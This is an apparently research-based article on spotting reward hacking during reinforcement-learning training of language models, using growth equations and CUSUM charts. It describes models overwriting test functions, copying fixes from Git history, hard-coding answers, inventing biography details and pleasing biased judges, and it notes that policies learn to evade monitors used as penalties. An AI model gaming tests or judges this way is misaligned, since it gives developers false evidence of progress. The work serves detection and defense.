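# Detecting reward exploitation during training: signals for abrupt exploits and for gradual drift

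## How a model comes to exploit its reward during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after the initial training on text, to make them better at mathematics, programming, and open-ended work such as answering medical questions. Developers want results such as working code or sound advice, but these are hard to measure, so they reward something easier to measure that usually goes along with them, such as the results of automatic tests or a score from another language model. Reward hacking means gaining that reward by behavior that does not do the intended task, and an exploit is one identifiable behavior of this sort.

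Reward exploitation predates language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for completing it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats, and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

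The points in that game were the proxy reward, the score that training actually maximizes. The gold reward is the best available measure of what the developer wanted, and it is not used in training. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal treatment of the two. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. The paper proves that, across all stochastic policies (those that choose actions with some probability), two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, which would make it useless for training. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the set of policies is finite, but nobody knows beforehand which policies a training run will pass through, so a developer has to watch the run.

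### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses) produces a group of rollouts, which are full responses or attempts sampled separately so that they differ. A program or another model scores every rollout. An update to the policy's weights then makes the better-scored rollouts more probable and the worse-scored ones less so. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts per step.

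"Better" needs a yardstick, and the algorithm in that run, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, takes it from the group itself. If the rollouts for one prompt earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, rollout $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage raises the rollout's probability and a negative one lowers it, with a cap on how much a single update can gain from either. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method, GRPO, to avoid training a second network, about as large as the policy, which the older algorithm PPO uses to predict reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO runs often sample far more responses per prompt than other methods do, because each response is compared only with others to the same prompt.

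Training can strongly reinforce an exploit even when few rollouts find it. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass a test and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one rollout passes, its advantage is about +3.9. If all 16 pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt's rewards don't change the policy. The advantage doesn't depend on how a rollout earned its reward, so a lone success gets about +3.9 even if it is an exploit. The model can learn the exploit without planning to cheat, as long as it occasionally finds it by chance.

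Training usually also includes a penalty that discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, normally the starting model. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. GRPO in its original form subtracts this penalty from the quantity it maximizes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes KL divergence as the default metric to track, but says its drawback is that it lumps every kind of change together. Some recipes omit the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to do mathematics with tools, does so to encourage exploration.

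### Tests and judges

For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a rule. A program passes or fails the response by comparing the final number with the known answer or running the submitted code against test cases. Open-ended tasks have no such rule, so a language model acts as a judge and scores the response, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses two methods to compute a reward from a rubric. In the first, the reward is a weighted sum over the criteria. In the second, the judge uses the rubric to give the whole response a single rating from 1 to 10.

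Developers trust rule-based rewards more than learned reward models. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. For general chat data, where they had no alternative, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, having found that more steps could lead to hacking. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes the same risk in training medical models on rubric scores, where a model can learn to produce the features a rubric checks for without giving better answers.

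Models can also exploit tests. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training software agents, describes models fetching the official fix for a bug from the project's Git history, or copying the target function from a leftover build directory. The copied code is correct, so it would pass stricter tests too, and the exploit is visible only in the agent's actions.

### Two running examples

The coding example comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, in which Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LeetCode programming problems. Each training step has 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each. A response earns 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes all the tests. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer, but if the response defines its own function of that name, the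 new definition replaces the real one. Some replacements return without testing anything, while others print the test values without checking them or check only the easy cases from the problem statement. Nobody prompted or pretrained the model to do this, yet it ended up doing so in all ten unmonitored runs in the standard setting.

The gold reward in this example is easy to compute because the experimenters can run the original tests separately. But it does not reveal the exploit when a response solves the problem and also overwrites the function. Such a response is correct by the gold measure, even though its text contains the exploit. Wong and colleagues put these responses in a separate category.

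The exploit looks like success on a reward curve. Honest solutions make up about 35 percent of attempts when hacking breaks out, so the average reward is roughly 1.5 if nearly all the code compiles. The average approaches 3.5 if the policy overwrites the function every time. The developer sees the reward rise modestly, then steeply toward its maximum.

The medical example comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same small model on HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. One judge scores each answer against the rubric. A second judge checks only for a polite or reassuring closing and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds one. The experimenters added this bias deliberately to imitate the undocumented preferences of real judges. Because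 they log the two scores separately, they can see how much of the reward came from the advice and how much from the closing, which a developer normally cannot. They use the first judge's score as the gold reward, but that score is itself an estimate. When two of the experimenters marked a sample of responses by hand, their marks differed from it by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The reward curve here has no obvious ceiling. If the share of answers with a soothing closing gradually rises from none to all, the average reward gradually rises by half a point, with no change in the advice. Wang and colleagues put the start of hacking in this run at step 68. The finished model scored 43.2 on HealthBench. Training without the planted bonus had raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, so the bonus eliminated nearly all of the improvement.

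### Why a rising reward settles nothing

Wang and colleagues write the judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the gold reward, $B$ is whatever the judge's biases add, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Hacking, in their definition, is a period in which the expected value of $B$ grows while that of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. The training log contains only $J$. A steady rise in $J$ fits a model that is learning medicine, a model that is learning to sound kind, and a model that is getting worse at medicine while its manner improves faster. In the coding example the ambiguity is plainer still, because an honest solution and an overwritten test both earn exactly 3.5.

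A third task from Wong and colleagues shows how misleading a rising reward can be. The model writes short biographies, and its reward is the sum of scores for detail, factual correctness and writing quality, with detail counted twice. Over training, the average reward on test prompts rose from 1.26 to 2.42, but correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11 because the model had learned to pad its paragraphs with invented dates and names. Even with detail counted only once, the total rose from 0.96 to 1.46, so a developer who checked the run with this fairer score would still have thought the model was improving.

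The shape of the reward curve gives some information, since exploitation can begin abruptly or develop gradually, but a jump does not prove exploitation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's performance jumped at about step 8,200, when Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length of its responses. They knew that this change caused the jump, but the reward curve alone would not have shown it.

### What makes a signal worth watching

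A developer therefore needs other signals alongside the reward. An obvious measure of such a signal is its lead time, the number of training steps between its alarm and the onset step, at which exploitation passes a stated threshold. Lead time depends heavily on how that threshold is set. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, place onset at the first step where at least half the rollouts hack. Wang and colleagues require both a gap between the proxy and gold scores and a minimum share of the exploit among top-scoring responses, and they try twelve combinations of cutoffs between 15 and 30 percent for that share. In one of their slower runs, where the judge favored a rigid three-part format, onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the cutoffs, so an alarm at step 290 could have a lead time as short as 11 steps or as long as 153. Deng and colleagues also found that onset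 varies between repeated runs of the same recipe, so an early alarm in one run is weak evidence that a signal is early in general.

Making a monitor more sensitive catches more hacks but also flags more honest responses. Wong and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on responses from the coding task. At a strict setting, it caught 13 percent of the hacks and flagged under 1 percent of honest responses. At a loose setting, it caught 88 percent of the hacks and flagged 40 percent of honest responses. Even a low false alarm rate produces many flags during training. With 256 rollouts per step, a monitor that wrongly flags 5 percent of honest responses raises about 13 flags at every step before any hacking has begun, so a developer has to watch for a change in the rate of flags and cannot stop the run at the first one.

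Cost limits how much a monitor can read. Averaging logged rewards costs almost nothing, but a large judge that checks every rollout of a 400-step coding run has to read about 102,000. Monitors therefore usually read only a sample. One simple monitor that Wang and colleagues tested read three rollouts at each of 16 steps, for less than a cent per run. But if an exploit occurs in 1 percent of responses, a sample of three has only about a 3 percent chance of including it, and catching an exploit while it is still rare would give the most lead time.

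The hardest requirement for a signal is that it keep working when the policy is trained against it. A signal that developers only monitor puts no direct pressure on the policy, but once it lowers the reward of the responses it flags, the policy can get more reward by evading it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both uses in one project. Within the training loop, a judge examined code submissions that had passed the tests and set the reward of any successful hack to zero. Separate reviews of whole groups of rollouts, which checked for suspicious solutions and inconsistent grades, were used for diagnosis.

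A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it holds up when used during training. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random, so that the errors had no pattern for the policy to learn. Used as a penalty, the artificial monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real judges and probes that were equally or more accurate before training. The real monitors made consistent errors, which the policy learned to exploit.

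## Why some exploitation appears abruptly and some gradually

How much warning a developer can get depends on how the exploitation spreads. In abrupt onset, a rare exploit grows from 1 percent to 50 percent of rollouts in a number of steps that is small relative to the length of the run. In gradual drift, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward slowly falls behind, with no single exploit to track and no clear starting point. Developers must therefore define drift using averages. With both rewards on the same scale, the mean proxy reward minus the mean gold reward grows over hundreds of steps, and no one behavior accounts for most of the growth.

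### How a rare exploit takes over

The simplest model of abrupt onset follows the exploit's odds, $p/(1-p)$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze an update that maximizes the expected advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the previous step's policy. Such an update multiplies the probability of each behavior by $e^{\eta A}$, where $A$ is the behavior's average advantage and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The rescaling cancels when one probability is divided by another, so the exploit's odds grow by a factor of $e^k$ per step, where

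$$k = \eta\,(A_{\text{exploit}} - A_{\text{rest}}).$$

The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by $k$ per step. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, which gives the growth equation

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p(1-p).$$

An exploit spreads slowly at first because the policy rarely produces it, and slowly again at the end because nearly all rollouts already use it.

If an exploit starts at a share of 0.0001, or one rollout in 10,000, and its log-odds rise by $k = 0.1$ per step, it needs about 46 steps to reach 1 percent and 46 more to reach 50 percent. The log-odds are −9.21 at the start, −4.60 at 1 percent and 0 at 50 percent. While the exploit is rare, its share doubles about every seven steps, but the average reward hardly moves until the last few doublings. A batch of 256 rollouts contains two or three exploits at step 46 and about 128 at step 92. The increase looks abrupt partly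 because it is measured as a share, since the log-odds rise at a constant rate throughout.

The constant $k$ is large when few other rollouts in an exploit's group succeed. When $m$ of the $G$ rollouts in a GRPO group succeed and the rest fail, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-m)/m}$, whatever the two reward values are. For a lone success among 16, this gives $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$. If five other rollouts solve the problem honestly, an exploit's advantage is only about 1.3, and if all the other 15 do, it is zero. Exploits are therefore reinforced most strongly on problems the model can't yet solve.

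Treating $k$ as constant is reasonable for the coding example. Suppose the exploit always passes and other rollouts pass 35 percent of the time, roughly the pass rate of honest rollouts when hacking breaks out. With large groups, the exploit's average advantage exceeds that of the other rollouts by about 1.4 while the exploit is rare, and by 1.3 to 1.4 until it makes up half the rollouts.

The equation still simplifies the real update. *Rate or Fate?* also analyzes plain GRPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the previous policy. If the exploit is the only way to pass, its share then grows in proportion to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, which is much slower when $p$ is small. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also notes that ordinary gradient ascent only approximately follows this kind of growth equation. If both versions grow equally fast at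 $p = 0.5$, the plain one takes about 900 steps to go from $p = 0.0001$ to $0.01$ and about 98 more to reach $0.5$, so a long period without visible exploitation is poor evidence that a run is safe.

Chance also affects when an exploit appears. With 256 rollouts per step, a behavior that occurs in 0.01% of rollouts turns up about once in 39 steps, and training can't reinforce it until it appears. Rad and colleagues compare the noise from small groups to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in small populations. This randomness is one reason two runs of the same recipe can start exploiting the reward at different steps.

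An exploit also competes with honest solutions that earn the same reward. In the same analysis, under plain GRPO, the more common of two equally rewarded behaviors gains share and eventually displaces the other. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar feedback for GRPO and two of its variants, GSPO and DAPO. By this logic, an exploit should die out on problems the model already solves and take over on those it can't. But the model uses the same weights for all problems, so a habit learned on hard ones can spread to easy ones.

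### A rough test of the equation

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that offers reinforcement learning tools, reports data that can be compared with the equation. The experimenters trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run. The last column of the table gives the constant $k$ that would take the word from its starting share to its final share in the observed time.

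| Rewarded word | Share before training | Steps to 50 percent | Implied $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

If the growth equation held exactly, the last column would be constant. It is nearly constant for the two words that start above 1 percent, but it falls by about half for "ocean" and "copper" and by more for "tuesday". Plain GRPO would produce this kind of slowdown, and so would waiting for rare samples. The word itself may also matter. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, whereas rewarding "Tuesday" changed the kind of story the model wrote and shifted the shares of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points. The three lowest starting shares match one, two and three occurrences in 640 responses,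 so they may be rough estimates.

Even so, the rarest word appeared in nearly half the responses by the end of the run. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, and the figures support this at least down to a rate of about one response in 600.

In another experiment, the hidden word was "silver" and the model also had to follow a list of visible writing rules. The word's share stayed near zero, then rose to about 50 percent over roughly 20 steps. The variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of the share reaching 50 percent. The growth equation predicts this for a binary reward, because the variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, the same factor that governs the speed of growth.

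### How a graded score drifts

Now suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1, scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, and a reassuring phrase adds 0.02. The phrase raises an answer's advantage by 0.1 standard deviations, compared with about 1.4 for the exploit in the coding example. With the same step size, $k$ is about 0.007, and the phrase takes about 300 steps to go from 10 percent of answers to 50 percent.

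If twenty such features spread together, the average score rises by 0.16 in that time, even though the advice does not improve. Each feature is common from the start, and none changes an answer's score enough to make it stand out. A developer who reads the highest-scoring answers will find a mix of good advice and pleasant manner, much like the answers from a hundred steps earlier.

This slow pace depends on the answers in a group also differing in other ways that affect their reward. If sixteen answers are equally good and only one contains the phrase, the phrase is the only source of variation in reward. GRPO divides each answer's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so that answer gets the full advantage of 3.9, however small the bonus. A weak bias in a judge can therefore become a strong training signal once the policy's answers are otherwise alike.

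The "silver" experiments are consistent with this. Prime Intellect kept the hidden bonus for the word "silver" fixed and changed how the visible rules counted toward the reward. When the visible score was stuck near zero because an answer had to satisfy every rule, the word reached 50 percent in 38 steps. It took 47 and 51 steps in two settings where the visible score was at its maximum from the start, and 58 and 77 steps in two where the model could still improve that score. Forbidding the letter "v", which rules out "silver", made hacking more likely, apparently because it also capped the visible score. There is only one figure per setting, so the small differences may be noise, but the overall order fits the prediction that an exploit spreads faster when the model has little to learn from legitimate work.

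### Does the type of reward fix the regime?

A common argument infers the regime from the type of reward:

1. Tests give binary reward, whereas judges give graded reward.
2. Binary reward makes exploits rare and all-or-nothing, so that each either fails or earns everything.
3. Rare, all-or-nothing exploits spread abruptly, and small graded gains accumulate slowly.
4. Therefore exploitation is abrupt in coding and gradual in judge-graded training.

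The third premise is the soundest, since it follows from the growth equation when legitimate work leaves room for a large advantage gap. The first is often false. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on the fraction of tests passed, which is a graded reward. A judge can return a yes or no, and rubrics often contain items that an answer either satisfies or doesn't. The planted bonus in the medical example is also binary.

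The coding runs in that experiment also showed both gradual drift and a later breakout. The incomplete test program allowed three exploits: returning an object that compares as equal to anything, ending the program before a test could fail, and adding a configuration file that changes how the tests run. The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Before the open exploits became dominant, a growing share of solutions passed the incomplete tests but only some of the full set. Beigi and colleagues call these solutions "narrow-honest". The hack rate then rose to about 0.65 over the last sixty steps. A developer watching only for a jump would have missed the earlier drift.

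The second premise confuses how rare an exploit is at the start with the kind of reward used. Initial rarity depends on the policy and the prompt. The forest-story experiment used the same kind of binary reward for every word, yet the starting shares ranged from 0.16 percent to 83.59 percent. Earlier training can also raise the starting share. In *Countdown-Code*, models can either solve arithmetic puzzles or tamper with the tests. The paper reports that hacking resurfaced during reinforcement learning, and that it was enough for 1 percent of the data for supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) to be hacking examples.

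Some coding exploits can also develop gradually. For example, a program can hard-code the answers to visible tests instead of computing them. If the reward is the fraction of 20 tests passed, each hard-coded answer earns 0.05, so the policy can move from an incomplete solution, to one with a few special cases, to a bare list of answers without a large gain at any step. The right answers also differ from problem to problem, whereas a function that overwrites the tests works unchanged on all of them. Hard-coding can therefore spread slowly. But if passing all the visible tests earns full reward and passing most of them earns nothing, the gain is abrupt.

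Some coding exploits hardly spread. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit in which reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the group expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one coding problem to another. Yet a Qwen 3 model hacked in all ten of the standard, unmonitored runs in the coding example, perhaps because one trick worked on every problem there.

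The conclusion also fails for judges, since Wang and colleagues found that the use of most planted shortcuts surged within 100 steps of onset. The type of reward is still a fair basis for a first guess, because tests more often leave one large loophole, while judges more often have many mild biases. But the size of the largest available exploit, how much it stands out, and whether it works across prompts are better guides.

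### Simulating the onset before a run

The growth equation gives the exploit a single share across all prompts. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks each prompt separately to predict, before a run starts, when hacking will take over. Their data come from 325 GRPO runs with 33 training recipes on LeetCode problems, which produced over 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU hours.

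In 305 of the runs, the loophole is the one from the coding example, where a response can overwrite run_tests(). In the other 20, the prompt asks for the simplest possible code that passes the examples in the problem statement, and passing those examples earns full reward. The exploit is to hard-code the example answers. The experimenters count a response as a hack only if it passes every visible example and none of the other tests, which excludes honest attempts that miss some edge cases. Such faulty attempts were relatively common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated training.

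For each prompt, the simulator stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, hacks, or does something else. At each simulated step it draws a group of outcomes for every prompt in the batch and weights them by reward relative to the group, as GRPO does. It then updates the probabilities according to

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where $S_t$ contains the probabilities for all prompts, $B_t$ contains the sampled outcomes, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, much as $e^k$ does in the simpler model. The term $\beta$ adds new ones, so that rewarding a hack on one problem can raise the chance of hacking on another. The actual program applies the update to log-odds and smooths it over time. The experimenters fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to step-by-step records of real runs, after which the simulator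 can try out other recipes without training a model.

For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset, at the 50 percent threshold, was off by 11.3 percent on average, and its rank correlation with the real onset was 0.85. Estimating the onset from five real runs of each recipe was less accurate, with an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much between runs.

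These figures are impressive, but they slightly overstate the simulator's accuracy. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, has zero error for both methods, probably because neither the real runs nor the simulated ones reached 50 percent. The evaluation assigns the final step as the onset for any run that doesn't reach that level. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9 percent. All eight recipes use the overwriting loophole, so the results provide little evidence about the simulator's accuracy on hard-coded answers.

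The method also requires extra compute. The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model. To measure the starting probabilities, Deng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems. That is about a million responses, roughly the total generated by twenty ordinary runs of 200 steps. The simulator is worth this compute when a developer wants to compare many recipes for the same model and problems.

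Changes to the training recipe clearly affected when hacking began. Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 toward 64 could make it start earlier. More samples make a rare exploit more likely to turn up, and a lone success gets an advantage of about 7.9 in a group of 64, compared with 3.9 in a group of 16. Starting with easy problems, a common choice, also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. The experimenters suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, and that honest solutions to those problems are too rare to compete with an exploit.

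They then used the simulator to choose four prompt orders designed to delay hacking. In real training, hacking onset came 96.6 percent later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones, and accuracy without hacking, measured before onset, was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. A developer can thus nearly double the time before hacking dominates without changing the reward, but the loophole remains and the model may still exploit it in a longer run.

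### Why the starting rate isn't enough

Prime Intellect reports that a word's frequency before training predicts how soon it takes over. The coding runs seem to conflict with this, because a policy that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach 50 percent.

The growth equation accommodates both findings. From a starting share $p_0$, the time to reach 50 percent is

$$t_{50} = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

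The wait depends only logarithmically on the exploit's starting share. With $k = 0.1$, an exploit that starts ten times rarer takes 23 steps longer. Halving $k$ doubles the wait. A policy with a starting share of 0.001 and $k = 0.05$ therefore needs about 138 steps, while one with a tenth of that starting share and $k = 0.1$ needs about 92.

The forest-story experiment changed the word but kept the model and recipe the same, so the starting share was likely to determine the order. The coding comparison involved different starting policies, which can differ in how fast they learn the exploit and in which problems they hack on. The pace varied among the "silver" runs even though the word was the same. Adding a prompt instruction not to write about metals moved the takeover from step 64 to step 41 in the small Llama model, perhaps because the instruction made related words more likely. The same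 instruction moved it from step 66 to step 53 in a 3-billion-parameter model.

Sampling the starting model for known exploits is still worthwhile, because it shows which of them training can already reinforce. To estimate when each exploit will appear, a developer also needs to know how fast it grows. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this problem with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

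### How the threshold moves the onset

A 50 percent threshold marks the point where hacking dominates the run, while a 2 percent threshold marks a much earlier stage, when the exploit has become established but hardly affects the average reward. In the worked example, the exploit passes 2 percent at about step 53 and 50 percent at about step 92, so the choice of threshold alone moves the onset by about 39 steps. An alarm at step 60 would be about 32 steps early by the 50 percent threshold and about 7 steps late by the 2 percent threshold.

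The lower threshold is closer to when a developer would want to act, but sampling noise affects it more. Six exploits in a batch of 256 are enough to cross 2 percent. When the true share is only 1 percent, about one batch in twenty contains that many by chance, so a developer needs to average over several steps. The measured onset also depends on what counts as a hack. Deng and colleagues include responses that solve the problem and also weaken the tests, whereas the original coding experiment put them in a separate category. Leaving them out would lower the measured share and delay the onset.

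The choice of threshold matters even more for gradual drift. A feature that grows at $k = 0.007$ takes more than 500 steps to go from 2 percent to 50 percent, and many of these runs are shorter than that.

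## Step changes in pass rates

Training on tests computes a pass rate at every step anyway, so watching it costs nothing extra. The difficulty is noise. Suppose a policy honestly passes 40 percent of its attempts and each step has 1,024 rollouts. If the rollouts are independent, the measured rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{1024}} \approx 0.0153,$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. An exploit raises the pass rate only when it rescues an attempt that would otherwise fail, and 60 percent of attempts would. If the policy uses it in 1 percent of those, the rate rises by 0.6 points, which nobody could see in a single step. At 5 percent the rise is 3 points, about two standard errors, and chance alone produces an upward swing that large roughly once in 40 steps.

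### The cumulative-sum rule

A lasting rise of 0.6 points affects every later step, so a developer can find it by adding steps together. The standard tool is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the rule. Let $z_t$ be the pass rate at step $t$ minus its normal level, divided by the standard error. Starting from $C_0 = 0$, compute

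$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - b)$$

and raise an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Subtracting the reference value $b$ makes the sum sink back toward zero as long as nothing has changed. The floor at zero stops a long quiet stretch from cancelling out later evidence. The best $b$ is half the size of the shift the developer wants to catch, and $h$ then sets the average time between false alarms.

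| Shift to catch, in standard errors | $b$ | $h$ for a false alarm every 200 steps | Every 500 steps | Every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.597 | 7.267 | 8.585 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.502 | 4.389 | 5.071 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.874 | 2.323 | 2.665 |

Because false alarms come at random, a detector that averages 200 steps between them has about a 63 percent chance of raising at least one during a healthy 200-step run. With an average of 1,000 steps between false alarms, the chance for the same run is about 18 percent.

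At the 1,000-step settings, the approximation in Bourazas's slides gives an average detection delay of three or four steps for the 3-point rise (with $b = 1$) and about 45 steps for the 0.6-point rise (with $b = 0.25$). A simpler rule, which raises an alarm whenever the pass rate at a single step is at least 3.09 standard errors above normal, has the same false alarm rate but takes about 8 steps to detect the 3-point rise and nearly 290 to detect the 0.6-point rise.

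These delays assume that the rise stays the same size, but an exploit keeps spreading. In the earlier worked example of the growth equation, the exploit reached half the rollouts at about step 92. Ignoring noise, the chart with $b = 1$ would cross its threshold at step 62, when the exploit is in just under 5 percent of rollouts. That is 30 steps before the 50 percent mark and 9 steps after the 2 percent mark. The more sensitive chart would cross at step 60 and the single-step rule at about step 68. Against an exploit that doubles every seven steps, CUSUM is therefore only six to eight steps faster than the single-step rule, but it is still worth using because it takes one line of code.

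After an alarm, the last step at which the sum was zero is an estimate of when the rise began. A developer can start reading rollouts at that step and look for a checkpoint saved before it.

### Correlated rollouts and a moving baseline

Rollouts aren't independent, because sixteen attempts at one problem tend to pass or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by a "design effect", which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as $1 + \rho(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of rollouts per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If the 1,024 rollouts come from 64 prompts and $\rho$ is 0.5, the variance is 8.5 times as large and the standard error is about 4.5 points. Detecting the 3-point rise then takes about 20 steps. A developer who still assumed independence and used a standard error of 1.5 points, with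 $b = 1$ and $h = 2.665$, would get a false alarm about every seven steps. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for estimating the clustered standard error from the scores, so developers don't have to guess $\rho$.

Comparing each prompt with its own past removes the noise from which prompts happen to be in the batch. With $\rho = 0.5$ and perfectly known past rates, the standard error falls from 4.5 points to about 1.1. If the past rate comes from a single earlier visit of 16 rollouts, the noise in that rate raises the standard error to 1.5 points, still a third of its original value.

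The normal level also moves, since the policy is supposed to improve. Errors in the assumed level carry over from one step to the next, and CUSUM is sensitive to such correlation. Bourazas gives an example in which a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring observations cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 to 38. The usual remedy is to fit a model to data from before any problem and chart the differences from its predictions. In a training run this means fitting a learning curve, and nobody knows in advance what that curve should look like without exploitation.

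### Jumps without an exploit

Honest learning can also make pass rates jump suddenly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on puzzles in a programming language they had invented. The starting model solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each. During a warm-up phase, they rewarded the fraction of tests passed, and then they rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of programs passed every test. The rate then climbed suddenly, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family of puzzles. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that such plateaus and jumps arise in a simplified model of training when the data has large gaps between difficulty levels.

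A change in the data can also make the pass rate jump, even if the policy hasn't changed. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a pass rate of 70 percent, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 10 percent. The average is 40 percent. If the next part of the dataset has 55 percent easy prompts, the average becomes 43 percent, the same rise that an exploit in 5 percent of failing attempts would cause. Repairing a broken test environment has a similar effect. A developer should check the log of data and configuration changes before suspecting the policy.

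### Prompts solved for the first time

Per-prompt pass rates distinguish many of these cases. A change in the mix of prompts moves the average but not the rate for any one prompt. An exploit should be clearest on prompts that the policy has never solved, because there are no legitimate passes to confuse it with and its advantage is largest there. If 20 of the 64 prompts in a batch have never produced a pass, they account for 320 rollouts at 16 per prompt. An exploit used in 1 percent of otherwise failing attempts would produce about three passes there, few enough to read by hand.

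A prompt's first success is weak evidence of an exploit on its own. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, measured how often first successes occur in an ordinary mathematics run with 1,024 prompts. Within a few steps, about 120 prompts went from no correct rollouts to at least one, and about 116 went the other way. Most of these changes are random variation around a low pass rate. A stricter rule would count only prompts that jump from no passes to at least 4 out of 16, which a prompt with a true pass rate of 5 percent does less than 1 percent of the time. Comparing the number of changes in each direction also helps, because a reliable exploit should move more prompts from unsolved to solved than from solved to unsolved.

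The range of problems a model suddenly starts passing helps distinguish an exploit from a genuine breakthrough. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the sudden success came on a single family of puzzles that share a strategy. An overwritten test function works on every problem, so it would produce first successes on unrelated problems at about the same time. Zhu and colleagues also found that, before genuine breakthroughs, failed rollouts on prompts the model would soon solve showed more uncertainty in their opening tokens than failed rollouts on prompts that stayed unsolved. First successes without this earlier uncertainty might deserve suspicion, but the experiment did not include exploits.

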